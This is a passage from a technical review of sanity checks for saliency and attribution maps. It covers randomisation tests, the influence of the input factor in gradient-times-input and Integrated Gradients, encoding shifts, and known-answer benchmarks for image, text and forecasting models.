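Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a map should depend on the model but question the tasks used to test this. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and an ImageNet photograph often shows one centred object. If a random network already responds to the object, its map can highlight the same pixels as a trained network's map, and both maps can be right. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

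They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use different parts of the image from a random one. In one, they deleted the lower half of randomly selected MNIST digits, and the network had to detect whether it was missing. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. In a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph determined the label, and they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77 per cent accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas those of a random network and of a network without the fine-tuning highlighted both photographs.

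Guided backpropagation passed these tests, although its maps had hardly changed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tasks may have caused the earlier failure, and that the tests may be so easy to pass that they can't separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores.

They tested only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. Gradient-times-input would probably also respond to the fine-tuning, because a network that ignores the baboon has a gradient close to zero there, and multiplying by the pixel values keeps the scores close to zero. It would do worse on the deleted half-digits. The evidence that a half is missing is in black pixels, which score zero under every network if black is encoded as 0. A better choice of task can reveal differences that don't show up on MNIST, but the input factor still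 affects the scores.

### What randomising from the top leaves in place

The parameter randomisation test also ranks methods differently from another common test of maps. Binder and colleagues took the 30 highest-scoring regions of a photograph, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and measured how far the class probability fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP lowered the probability more than replacing those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient-times-input or IG. Yet guided backpropagation does much worse than these last three methods in the randomisation test.

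One reason they give is that noise lowers similarity scores. If the scores in two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero, and the second factor of SSIM shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get close to the best possible result. Noise in the gradient makes gradient-times-input look more sensitive to the weights than it otherwise would, so it cannot explain why the bird stays visible.

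The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues kept the trained layers of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. The LRP maps still highlighted the same details, such as a face or the outline of a fish, and still marked a lake and a patch of grass as irrelevant. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, so an accurate map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation.

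Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. The part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection stayed almost the same, and the part that came through the random weights was too weak to change the map as a whole.

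These arguments apply to the early steps of the cascade, when some layers are still trained. Binder and colleagues' theorem about large activations also applies at the end, when every layer is random, but the activations below the random layers are then the pixel values themselves. In that case, the theorem describes input domination, which Binder and colleagues defend as accurate but which makes a map less useful for debugging a model.

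Binder and colleagues recommend the test only for checking whether the weights affect a method's maps at all, not for ranking methods that pass. They also point out that a partly random network is an implausible model that nobody would deploy. Their own blurring test has a similar weakness because it feeds the network partly implausible images.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. To reduce the influence of noise, they averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image. They also randomised the layers from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers could not pass on the original features. Averaging made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps from before and after randomisation much more alike, as measured by SSIM. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16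 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some of the gap between methods, but most of the gap remained after averaging.

Their second version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

ξ = −Σ p · log p

where p is the share of scores in each bin. The result of the test is the relative increase in ξ after full randomisation. The idea is that the map of a random network should be less orderly. But a histogram contains no information about where the scores are, so this version cannot detect input domination. A map could keep the outline of a digit and pass because its scores within the strokes became more varied. Conversely, if randomisation moved every score to a different pixel without changing any values, ξ would stay the same and the method would fail.

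### Comparing the scores of different labels

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* modifies gradient-times-input. The modified method computes gradient-times-input for every label and compares their scores at each pixel. A positive score stays in the chosen label's map only if no other label has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score stays only if no other label has a lower one. All other scores become zero.

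The competition works because all the labels share the same input factor at a given pixel. If xᵢ is positive, the label with the largest product is the one with the largest gradient, so the brightness of the pixel has no influence on which label wins. In a random network, each of k labels is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, and equally likely to have the lowest. The chosen label therefore keeps about 2/k of the nonzero pixels, which is a fifth of them for ten digits and 0.2 per cent for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. (The paper gives 1/k, which counts only the highest scores.)

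The map of VGG-19 became almost blank once the final layer was randomized, and the 3 disappeared from the map of the network trained on shuffled labels. The maps of the trained VGG-19 looked about as good as ordinary gradient-times-input maps. The paper explains this by the predicted label's large logit. When the scores add up to the logit, a label with a much larger logit than the others has more score to distribute across the pixels, so it wins more of them.

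An almost blank map would be a sign to the user that something is wrong with the network, and the ordinary product gives no such sign. But the scores that remain after the competition still include the input as a factor, so their ranking can follow the image.

### Edges without an input factor

An outline can survive even without multiplying the gradient by the input. In the single-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed, the gradient itself marks edges, and different filters can mark the same edge. In the earlier example with the pixels 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, the two pixels at the edge had gradients of −2 and 1. A filter that computes twice each pixel minus three times its left neighbour gives −3 and 2. Both gradients are zero elsewhere, so the two plain gradient maps look much alike although the weights differ. However, a filter that adds each pixel to its left neighbour keeps all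 the units active, so the gradient is the same on both sides of the edge and does not mark it.

When Adebayo and colleagues applied such a network to an image, the maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and guided backpropagation all resembled the output of an edge detector. They attribute this to the convolutional structure. In the earlier paper, Adebayo and colleagues had conjectured more broadly that maps mostly follow the features in a network's lower layers, and that the architecture largely determines these features even when the weights are random. They support this with an experiment by other researchers, in which a classifier trained on the features of a random convolutional network misclassified only 2 per cent of MNIST digits.

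Guided backpropagation is the clearest example of a method whose maps follow the image even though it doesn't multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps did not change on any of their networks, no matter how many layers were random. For one of these networks, an Inception v4 that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the maps looked virtually the same when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied photographs by the output of an edge detector, setting everything except the edges to zero. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for the original and altered photographs.

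Unlike guided backpropagation, gradient-times-input uses a gradient that responds to the weights. On the randomised Inception v3, the plain gradient lost the bird while the product kept it, which suggests that the outline came mainly from the input factor. But the gradient of a deep network may still contain part of the image beneath the noise. SmoothGrad has no input factor, yet *Trustworthy Machine Learning* compares its maps of the same randomised network to a noisy edge detector. Hedström and colleagues also found that similarity rose after they averaged the plain gradient, which is consistent with this. The input factor and the gradient can therefore both contribute to the outline, and their relative importance can differ between networks.

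### Repetitions in 2026

A 2026 repeat of the cascade gives exact values for the end of the test. It used three networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and 565 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. The table shows how similar each trained network's maps are to those of its randomised copy. "Rank" is the Spearman correlation between the maps' absolute values.

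| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, rank | ResNet-50, HOG | ViT-B/16, rank | ViT-B/16, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| IG | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.340 | 0.224 | 0.351 | – | – |
| Epsilon-LRP | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
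| Gamma-LRP | 0.092 | 0.370 | 0.254 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.234 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.861 |

VGG-16 is the cleanest test because all its layers were random. ResNet-50 kept its trained batch-normalisation layers. ViT-B/16 kept its trained LayerNorm layers, positional embedding, class token and the projections that determine which parts of the image attend to which. Some of the similarity on these two networks may come from these trained parts. This could explain why the plain gradient's rank correlation was 0.148 on ResNet-50 but 0.013 on VGG-16, although ResNet-50's skip connections could also be responsible.

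On VGG-16, epsilon-LRP gives the same scores as gradient-times-input if ε is tiny and the denominator includes the biases. In that case, the difference between 0.013 for the plain gradient and 0.341 for epsilon-LRP comes mostly from multiplying by the input. A value of 0.341 is plausible, since random gradients alone gave a correlation of 0.26 in the earlier calculation for a typical photograph. It is far below the nearly 1.0 for MNIST. On photographs, most of the ranking of individual pixels depends on the weights, even if a viewer can still see the object.

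The values for LIME show how much a similarity measure can depend on the form of a map. LIME divides the image into regions of similar colour, hides some of them at a time, and gives each region one score based on how the predictions change. The borders of the regions come from the image, so they are the same for every network. On VGG-16 this was enough for a HOG similarity of 0.864, although the rank correlation was only 0.257. (The zeros for ResNet-50 stand for blank maps, because the randomised network's output no longer depended on the regions.)

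*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a much stronger resemblance on VGG-16. The paper rewrites a network as the difference of two monotone parts and applies epsilon-LRP to them, which amounts to a scaled form of gradient-times-input. After the last three layers were randomized, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99. But the layers below kept their trained weights, so Binder and colleagues' objection applies. The monotone parts may also contribute to the resemblance, because a backward pass without negative weights can converge to a single pattern, as it does under the z-plus rule.

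In other repetitions of the test, IG responded clearly to the weights. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, reset ten randomly chosen layers in several networks and compared the maps from before and after for 32 photographs of pets per run. They measured change as one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps, and found moderate to high change for all the methods, including IG. If the maps are signed, this measure can be high even when the outline of the animal survives, because scrambling the signs is enough to bring the correlation close to zero.

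*qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested six attribution methods on a vision transformer, using 28 images and four measures. After full randomisation, the IG maps had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the original ones but a cosine similarity of 0.628. The cosine is weak evidence of a resemblance, since two unrelated maps of absolute Gaussian noise would score about 0.64. The paper calls IG the most sensitive method on all four measures, but this is true of only two. On a third, the overlap between the top tenths of the scores, IG had 22.5 per cent, against 10 per cent by chance, and only one other method had more.

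## Comparing maps with and without the input factor

Integrated Gradients (IG) seemed sensitive to the weights in some of these tests and insensitive in others. We can measure how much the input factor contributes by computing the same method with and without it. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues did this for photographs and text in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). The factor kept the image visible in maps of photographs after the weights were randomized, but it made little difference on text.

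### Photographs

Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised an Inception network layer by layer from the top, as Adebayo and colleagues had done, and repeated each step ten times with new random weights. They compared the full IG map with a map of the average gradient alone.

From the third layer on, the maps without the input factor looked random, while the maps with it still showed the image. Without the factor, the structural similarity (SSIM) between maps from before and after randomisation was almost half of what it was with the factor. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised. The factor therefore preserved the structure of the image but not the order of the signed scores, because random weights scramble the signs.

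The main experiment used a single image, so its ten runs per layer show how much the result varies with the random weights but not with the image. Averages over ten images had a similar pattern, though ten is still a small sample. The result agrees with the 2026 test on 565 photographs, in which the plain gradient had a lower rank correlation than IG on all three networks.

Some of the difference in SSIM may come from noise, which lowers SSIM whatever its source. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, the squared difference between the output change predicted from the scores and the actual change. For full IG they used the step from the baseline to the input, so the infidelity measures how badly the scores violate completeness. It averaged 2.8 for the trained network and 12.7 million after the top three blocks were randomized. They suggest that random weights make the gradients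 so noisy that the average along the path becomes inaccurate, although the random network's outputs may also have been larger. Replacing the ReLUs with smoother softplus units lowered the infidelity considerably.

The average gradients of the random networks were therefore partly numerical noise, and more accurate ones might have looked more like the original map. But noise cannot explain why the full maps still showed the image. The version without the input factor had much lower infidelity, at 0.0001 for the trained network. This does not mean it is more faithful, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested that version with small random changes to the image instead of the whole step from the baseline.

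The same contrast appeared on MNIST. For a network trained on shuffled labels, the digit was visible in the full IG maps, but the maps without the input factor showed almost no trace of it. On Inception, DeepLIFT without its input factor also responded to random weights, but guided backpropagation again did not.

### Text

For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the SST-2 film reviews and randomised its layers in the same way. IG scores changed as soon as the first layer was random, both with and without the input factor. The median cosine similarity between the old and new scores was close to zero in both cases.

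They explain that a token's embedding consists of many numbers that a reader can't interpret, so the display adds up the scores for these numbers to give one score per token. Positive and negative products can then cancel. They add that embeddings lack the strong spatial patterns of images and that the factors vary little.

Gradient-times-input products can cancel when they are summed into a token's score. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (4, 4) and (1, 1), and a model's gradients for them are (1, −1) and (1, 1). The products are (4, −4) and (1, 1), so the tokens score 0 and 2. With a second model's gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the products are (4, 4) and (1, −1), and the tokens score 8 and 0. Under both models, each product has the same absolute value as the matching embedding entry, but the summed scores rank the tokens in opposite orders.

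When a token's scores are summed over its embedding dimensions, positive and negative terms can cancel, but the input still affects the result. If the gradients are independent Gaussian noise, the sum is a Gaussian number times a single input factor, the length of the token's embedding. The embedding (4, 4) is four times as long as (1, 1), so its token gets the larger absolute score with a probability of (2/π) · arctan(4), or 84 per cent. A pixel with the value 4 has the same probability of getting a larger absolute score than a pixel with the value 1.

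The effect on the ranking is therefore small only if the embeddings have similar lengths. If the lengths typically vary by about 10 per cent, the earlier formula gives a correlation of less than 0.01 between the logarithms of two random product maps. The small variation in the factors is probably a more important reason for the result on text than the cancellation. In a model whose embeddings had very different lengths, the input could still dominate.

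The contrast between images and text also looks larger in the numbers than it is, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Cosine similarity takes the signs of the scores into account, so random signs bring it close to zero even when the sizes of the scores follow the input. They also computed the signed rank correlation for both, and by that measure IG changed completely on photographs too. Comparing the tokens' absolute scores would be a better test of whether the input dominates on text.

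### What dropping the factor costs

Without the input factor, the scores no longer add up to the change in output. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, at x = 11 and a baseline of zero, IG gives the correct contribution of 1, but the average gradient is 1/11. For the two investments, the average gradients are 1.05 and 10. Their sum, 11.05, is not an amount of money, so it cannot be compared with the total capital of 115,000 dollars.

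Kokhlikyan and colleagues call the version without the factor local, because it describes sensitivity instead of contribution. But it averages sensitivity between the baseline and the input, and this average can differ from the sensitivity at the input. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0, but its average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1/2. The plain gradient is therefore the better choice for measuring how the output responds to a small change in the input.

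Removing the input factor means losing completeness, which has practical uses. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. Sundararajan and Taly print the sum of the scores below each IG map. For a random network, the user can tell from this sum that something is wrong even if the outline of the digit looks normal.

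The factor also makes the scores independent of the units. Suppose the investor records the first investment in thousands of dollars. Its value falls from 100,000 to 100 and its coefficient rises from 1.05 to 1,050. The gradient now ranks the first investment above the second, although the predictions haven't changed. The product is still 105,000. This is a strong reason to keep the factor for tabular data, where one column may contain ages and another incomes. It matters less for photographs, because all the pixels are on the same scale.

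When researchers drop the factor for text, they must also choose how to turn a token's gradient, which is a vector, into one score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists several options that researchers use, including the mean of the entries and the length of the vector. The length cannot show cancellation. In the two-token example, all the gradients have length √2, so both tokens get the same score under both models.

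Including the input factor can change the conclusion. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score by the length of BERT's gradient, the lowest by gradient-times-input and a middling one by IG. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could not tell whether this review supports the suspicion. The lowest score may be strongly negative, in which case gradient length and gradient-times-input might both indicate that the name matters. Gradient length still could not show whether the name counts for or against the predicted class, because a length is never negative.

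Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare their maps with and without the input factor. This takes little extra computation, because integrated gradients (IG) already computes the average gradient and the comparison doesn't require randomising the network. If an object is clear in the full map but missing from the average gradient, its outline comes from the input. If both maps highlight the same region, the highlighting is more likely to come from the model, although a convolutional network's gradient can also mark edges without the input factor.

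### Competition between class maps

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora start from the observation that product maps for different labels of the same image tend to look alike. They keep the input factor but remove the scores that do not distinguish the chosen label from the others. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, also reports that maps from many methods, including some that multiply by the input, stayed highly correlated when the user chose a different class.

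Competitive Gradient ⊙ Input (CGI) keeps the chosen label's score at a pixel only if it is the highest positive or the most negative score of any label. The table shows an example with four pixels and three labels, in which the network has chosen the label "3".

| Pixel | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "8" | CGI score for "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
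| C | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Gupta and Arora use completeness to justify removing pixel B. If each label's scores add up to its logit, B provides 24 per cent of the logit for "3" but 54 per cent of the logit for "8", so it is better evidence for "8". Completeness is not guaranteed for VGG-19 because it has biases, but Gupta and Arora found that for one randomly selected image, the sums of the scores rose roughly in line with the logits. They have no theory that explains this.

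CGI itself is not complete, because the remaining scores for "3" add up to 1.5 instead of 1.7. Its map also leaves out pixel B, which raises the logit for "3" but raises another logit more. If two breeds of dog share the same fur, the fur could disappear from the map of the predicted breed even though the network relies on it to recognise a dog. The rule is also abrupt, since B would regain its full score if its score for "8" fell from 0.7 to just below 0.4.

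The CGI map of VGG-19 became almost blank whichever single layer Gupta and Arora randomised, not only the final one. They also applied the competition to LRP on VGG-16, which made the bird much fainter but didn't remove it completely. They judged all these maps by eye.

The blank maps follow largely from the number of labels. If the labels' gradients at a pixel are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chosen label keeps its score with a probability of

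(2/k) · (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)

where k is the number of labels. For ten or more labels this is almost exactly 2/k. But for two labels it is 75 per cent, so most of an outline would survive in a random network. Gupta and Arora tested only networks with ten or 1,000 labels.

Gupta and Arora attribute the fuller maps of trained networks to the predicted label's large logit and support this with a simple model. By completeness, the logit is the inner product of the input and the gradient, so a large logit suggests that the two are correlated. When they scaled both vectors to length 1, the inner product for the predicted label was 0.1 to 0.2, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated vectors with 10,000 entries. They then simulated a second label whose gradient resembled the predicted label's in half of the pixels. After competition, a substantial part of the predicted label's total remained in both halves.

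This simulation has only one competing label, and the argument does not extend easily to 1,000 labels. A pixel keeps its score if the predicted label has the highest or lowest gradient there. With independent Gaussian gradients of equal size, this happens at 0.2 per cent of pixels, whether or not the predicted label's gradient is correlated with the input. The correlation only makes more of the scores that are kept positive.

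The size of the gradients has a much larger effect. The predicted label would keep about 11 per cent of the pixels if its gradients were typically twice as large as those of the other labels. Larger gradients may therefore be the main reason the trained VGG-19 still gives a recognisable map. Gupta and Arora also point out that each label concentrates its scores on relatively few pixels. If each label used 20 per cent of the pixels, two labels would compete on only 4 per cent. But with ten labels, only about 13 per cent of the predicted label's pixels would be free of competition.

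### Whether passing the test shows faithfulness

A method can pass the randomisation test without showing which features the network uses. Suppose a method displays the output of an edge detector when the network assigns more than 50 per cent probability to one class, and a blank image otherwise. If we replace the final layer of an ImageNet classifier with very small random weights, the 1,000 classes become almost equally likely and the map goes blank. The method passes, but for the trained network it shows only edges. Similarly, CGI's blank maps for random networks are weak evidence about whether a trained network uses the pixels that CGI keeps.

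Yona and Greenfeld suggest asking which method works better for a particular task instead of trying to rule methods out altogether. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the outcome of at least one randomisation test and, separately, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability under small changes. They also advise against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning solely on a method that barely responds to the weights.

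Gupta and Arora later helped to develop a test that requires a map for every label, described in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022). The test keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, turns the rest grey and records the probability of the label. The insertion score is the average of this probability over all possible numbers of pixels kept. A map is complete if its insertion score is not much lower than the probability for the whole image, and sound if it is not much higher. (This differs from completeness as a sum of scores.) For example, a network gave a photograph of a desk a 13 per cent probability of showing a desktop computer. One method's map for that label had an insertion score of 29 per cent, so its soundness was only 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44.

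The test used a ResNet-50 and 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The completeness and soundness scores in the table are averages of the worst value for each photograph, and the best possible score is 1.

| Map | Insertion score | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Random numbers | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Spot at the centre of the image | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

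Gradient-times-input did better than random numbers on all three measures. But a spot that depends on neither the photograph nor the network had higher insertion and completeness scores than gradient-times-input. Gupta and colleagues attribute this mostly to the objects being near the centre. When they used the corners of the photographs instead, the spot's insertion score fell to 0.62, still well above 0.34 for gradient-times-input and 0.35 for random numbers. A connected patch may be easier for the network to recognise than scattered pixels.

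The soundness of gradient-times-input is also hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues found that a method can raise its soundness considerably by returning the same map for every label, because it then does not search for evidence for the unlikely labels. Product maps dominated by the input also look similar for every label, which may have helped gradient-times-input reach a soundness of 0.80. CGI, which was designed to make the maps differ, is not in the comparison and does not seem to appear in later benchmarks, so the evidence for it is still mainly how its maps look.

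## Tests with known answers, and the choice of what counts as zero

Gupta and colleagues scored maps without knowing which pixels the network had used, which is partly why a spot at the centre of the image scored so well. Other researchers build the network or the data so that they know the right answer in advance. Their tests reveal a fault that tests with randomised networks don't. Gradient-times-input gives no credit to a feature whose value is zero, so its map depends on which value the encoding writes as zero.

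### Two encodings of the same digits

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, where pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and built a second network that gives the same outputs for the shifted images as the first gives for the originals.

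The two networks have the same weights and differ only in the biases of the first layer. If a unit there computes w·x + b and every image moves by a vector m, a new bias of b − w·m cancels the shift:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every unit therefore has the same activation for the same digit, and the gradients are the same too. The gradient-times-input scores are not, because the shift stays in the input factor:

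(xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model with three pixels, changing the encoding can move all the attribution from the strokes to the background. Let S = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃, and let the image have two white stroke pixels and one black background pixel, so x = (1, 1, 0). The output is 1 and the products of gradient and input are (2, −1, 0). The other encoding subtracts 1 from every pixel, so the same image becomes (0, 0, −1), and the model needs a bias of 4 to keep the output at −3 + 4 = 1. The products are now (0, 0, −3). In general, a pixel's score changes from w·x to w·(x − 1), so a stroke pixel's score goes from w to 0 and a background pixel's score goes from 0 to −w.

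Both sets of scores are correct. The second set sums to −3 because the output is 1 for this image and 4 for an all-zero input, which is a white image in the second encoding. The scores correctly explain why this image gets a lower output than a white one, since the black pixel is the only difference. But whoever chose the encoding, usually for convenience in training, probably didn't notice that they were also choosing which image to compare against.

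Kindermans and colleagues propose that an input shift with no effect on the model should not change the attribution map, a requirement they call input invariance. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation met it, but gradient-times-input, LRP and IG with an all-zero baseline did not. SmoothGrad averages the maps of another method, and it met the requirement only when that method did. The paper shows example heatmaps and no scores, but algebra is enough to show that gradient-times-input fails.

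IG gives identical maps in the two encodings if the baseline is a black image in both, which means 0 in the first and −1 in the second. The difference x − x′ and the activations along the whole path are then the same in both networks. Matching the baselines removes the dependence on the encoding but not input domination, because both maps are still the first network's original map, including any outline that came from the input.

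The encoding also affects the tests with random weights. For unrelated random gradients and an MNIST digit with 19 per cent white pixels, the earlier formula gives a rank correlation of 0.985 between the absolute maps if black is 0. If white is 0 instead, 81 per cent of the pixels are nonzero and the correlation falls to about 0.46. Changing the encoding could therefore make the same two networks look much more different, even though it affects neither network.

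### Shifts that draw a picture

A black baseline does not help with every shift. Kindermans and colleagues used a uniform black baseline, with every pixel set to the smallest value in the dataset. When they added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases, the baseline stayed uniform, so the difference x − x′ contained the checkerboard. The pattern appeared in the maps from gradient-times-input and from IG with either baseline.

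They then worked backwards from a hand-drawn cat. For a chosen image with gradient g, they wanted the map to equal the drawing ŝ, so they solved for the shift:

m = ŝ/g − x

Multiplying the shifted input x + m by the gradient g gives ŝ exactly. Limiting the shift m to between −0.3 and 0.3 kept the digit visible, and the cat still appeared in the gradient-times-input, LRP and IG maps. The network's predictions did not change.

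PatternAttribution was the only attribution method in the comparison that passed. It replaces the input with a pattern estimated from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output, and adding a constant to the inputs doesn't change that covariance.

IG would also have passed if its baseline had been shifted in the same way as the images, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. This matters in practice because many programs subtract the average training image from every photograph, a shift that differs from pixel to pixel. A black image then becomes the negative of the average image, so a uniform baseline does not represent black.

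### Squares and circles

These experiments show that two maps should agree, but not what either should look like. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, designed a task in which every pixel has a known score. Their images are 65 by 65 pixels and contain square and circular frames. Pixels on a frame are 1 and the rest are 0. They trained a convolutional network on 450,000 images to decide which shape covers more pixels, and it classified slightly over 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

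Relative to a blank image, each pixel of a square frame counts as +1 towards the answer "squares", each pixel of a circular frame as −1, and each background pixel as 0. The table shows how well the attribution maps of individual test images correlated with these scores, and whether the maps changed when Mamalakis and colleagues later subtracted 1 from every pixel.

| Map | Correlation with the known scores | After the shift |
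|---|---|---|
| LRP, z rule in dense layers and α1β0 rule in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 | Changed |
| The same, with a flat rule in the lowest layers | about 0.7 | Similar |
| Gradient-times-input, identical to LRP-z | 0.5–0.6 | Changed |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.5–0.6 | Changed |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Similar |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 | Similar |
| LRP, α1β0 rule throughout | 0.1–0.2 | Changed |

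Here α1β0 is another name for the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. The flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by passing them back through the network, and it compares the input with examples from the training data.

The image alone provides some of this agreement. One of the example images has 270 pixels on squares and 180 on a circle. If we use the image as its own attribution map, its correlation with the known scores is 0.19. For another image, with 342 pixels on a circle and 255 on squares, the correlation is 0.14. Gradient-times-input did much better because the gradient usually supplied the correct signs. The α1β0 rule did about as well as the image alone. It gave all the frames in these examples positive scores, so its map contained little beyond their positions.

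The combination of LRP rules at the top of the table may lead partly because of the test's design. Every pixel on a frame has the same true score, which favours smooth maps, and Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16 this combination mostly made whole regions stronger or weaker.

### When the object itself is zero

Assigning zero attribution to zero inputs helped in the original encoding, because the background was 0 and should score zero. After the shift, the frames were 0 and the background was −1. Mamalakis and colleagues adjusted the biases as in the MNIST experiment, so the predictions were unchanged. Gradient-times-input, IG and most of the LRP rules now gave the frames zero attribution and highlighted a thin line of background pixels around them. Far from the frames the gradient is close to zero, so only the background next to a frame has both a nonzero value and a nonzero gradient.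 The maps were very similar for a network trained from scratch on the shifted images.

They call this fault "ignorant to zero input". Someone who knew nothing about the task would conclude from such a map that the network ignores the frames. There are no scores for the shifted maps, but scoring them would have been slightly unfair to IG, because the known answer assumes a baseline of −1 and IG used 0. After the shift, a baseline of 0 is an image made up entirely of frame pixels. With a baseline of −1, IG would have returned its original map.

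Mamalakis and colleagues give a second example, the function F = cos(x₁) + … + cos(xₙ) at x = 0. Every feature adds cos(0) = 1 to the output, but gradient-times-input gives them all a score of zero. These scores are correct relative to an all-zero baseline, because the input equals the baseline and so there is no difference to explain. With a baseline of π/2, where the cosine is zero, IG would give each feature a score of 1. Features can therefore affect the output even when the map is all zeros.

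### A forecast with known equations

The Lorenz-63 forecasts allow another check, because the system's equations are known exactly. Higgs and colleagues used the equations to calculate how the state after 0.25 time units responds to small changes in the current x, y and z. They then built a reference for each method by replacing the network's gradients with these derivatives in the method's formula. The reference for sensitivity was the derivatives alone, the one for gradient-times-input and LRP was the derivatives times the state, and the one for IG used derivatives averaged along its path.

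At 500 sampled states, each method's scores had the same sign as its own reference in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, ignoring the smallest values. The correlation between the sizes of the scores was 0.86 to 0.99, except for one LRP rule. When a sensitivity method was compared with an attribution reference, or the reverse, signs agreed in 65 to 76 per cent of cases and the correlation was 0.19 to 0.33.

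These scores show that the network learned roughly the right derivatives, under each method's weighting. They do not show that multiplying by the state is a good idea, because the reference for gradient-times-input also multiplies by it. That shared factor would create some agreement in size even if the network's derivatives were wrong.

The input factor gives x and y low scores near the centre, where the forecast is most sensitive to them. It gives z large scores near the top of the attractor (the region the system moves in), because z is furthest from zero there.

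Higgs and colleagues point out that a low score can be right when a variable is near zero. If the inputs are standardised, zero is the average state, and a variable close to its average gives little reason for the forecast to differ from the average forecast. In the original units, zero is an equilibrium away from the attractor, so the scores explain the difference from a state that the system never visits. Neither choice of zero would help a forecaster decide which variable to measure most carefully, since that depends on sensitivity.

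### A digit next to a decoy

Some image tests are harder because the uninformative pixels are bright. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image is a stack of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other is a decoy, a square with lines through it that is the same for both labels. The blocks are stacked in random order. The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and setting the decoy block to zero changed almost none of their predictions.

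The gradients of an ordinary fully connected network and a ResNet-18 nevertheless highlighted both blocks. IG, LRP, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and occlusion did too, and some LRP maps on the ResNet-18 highlighted only the decoy. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the input, so that multiplication cannot be the only reason the decoy is highlighted.

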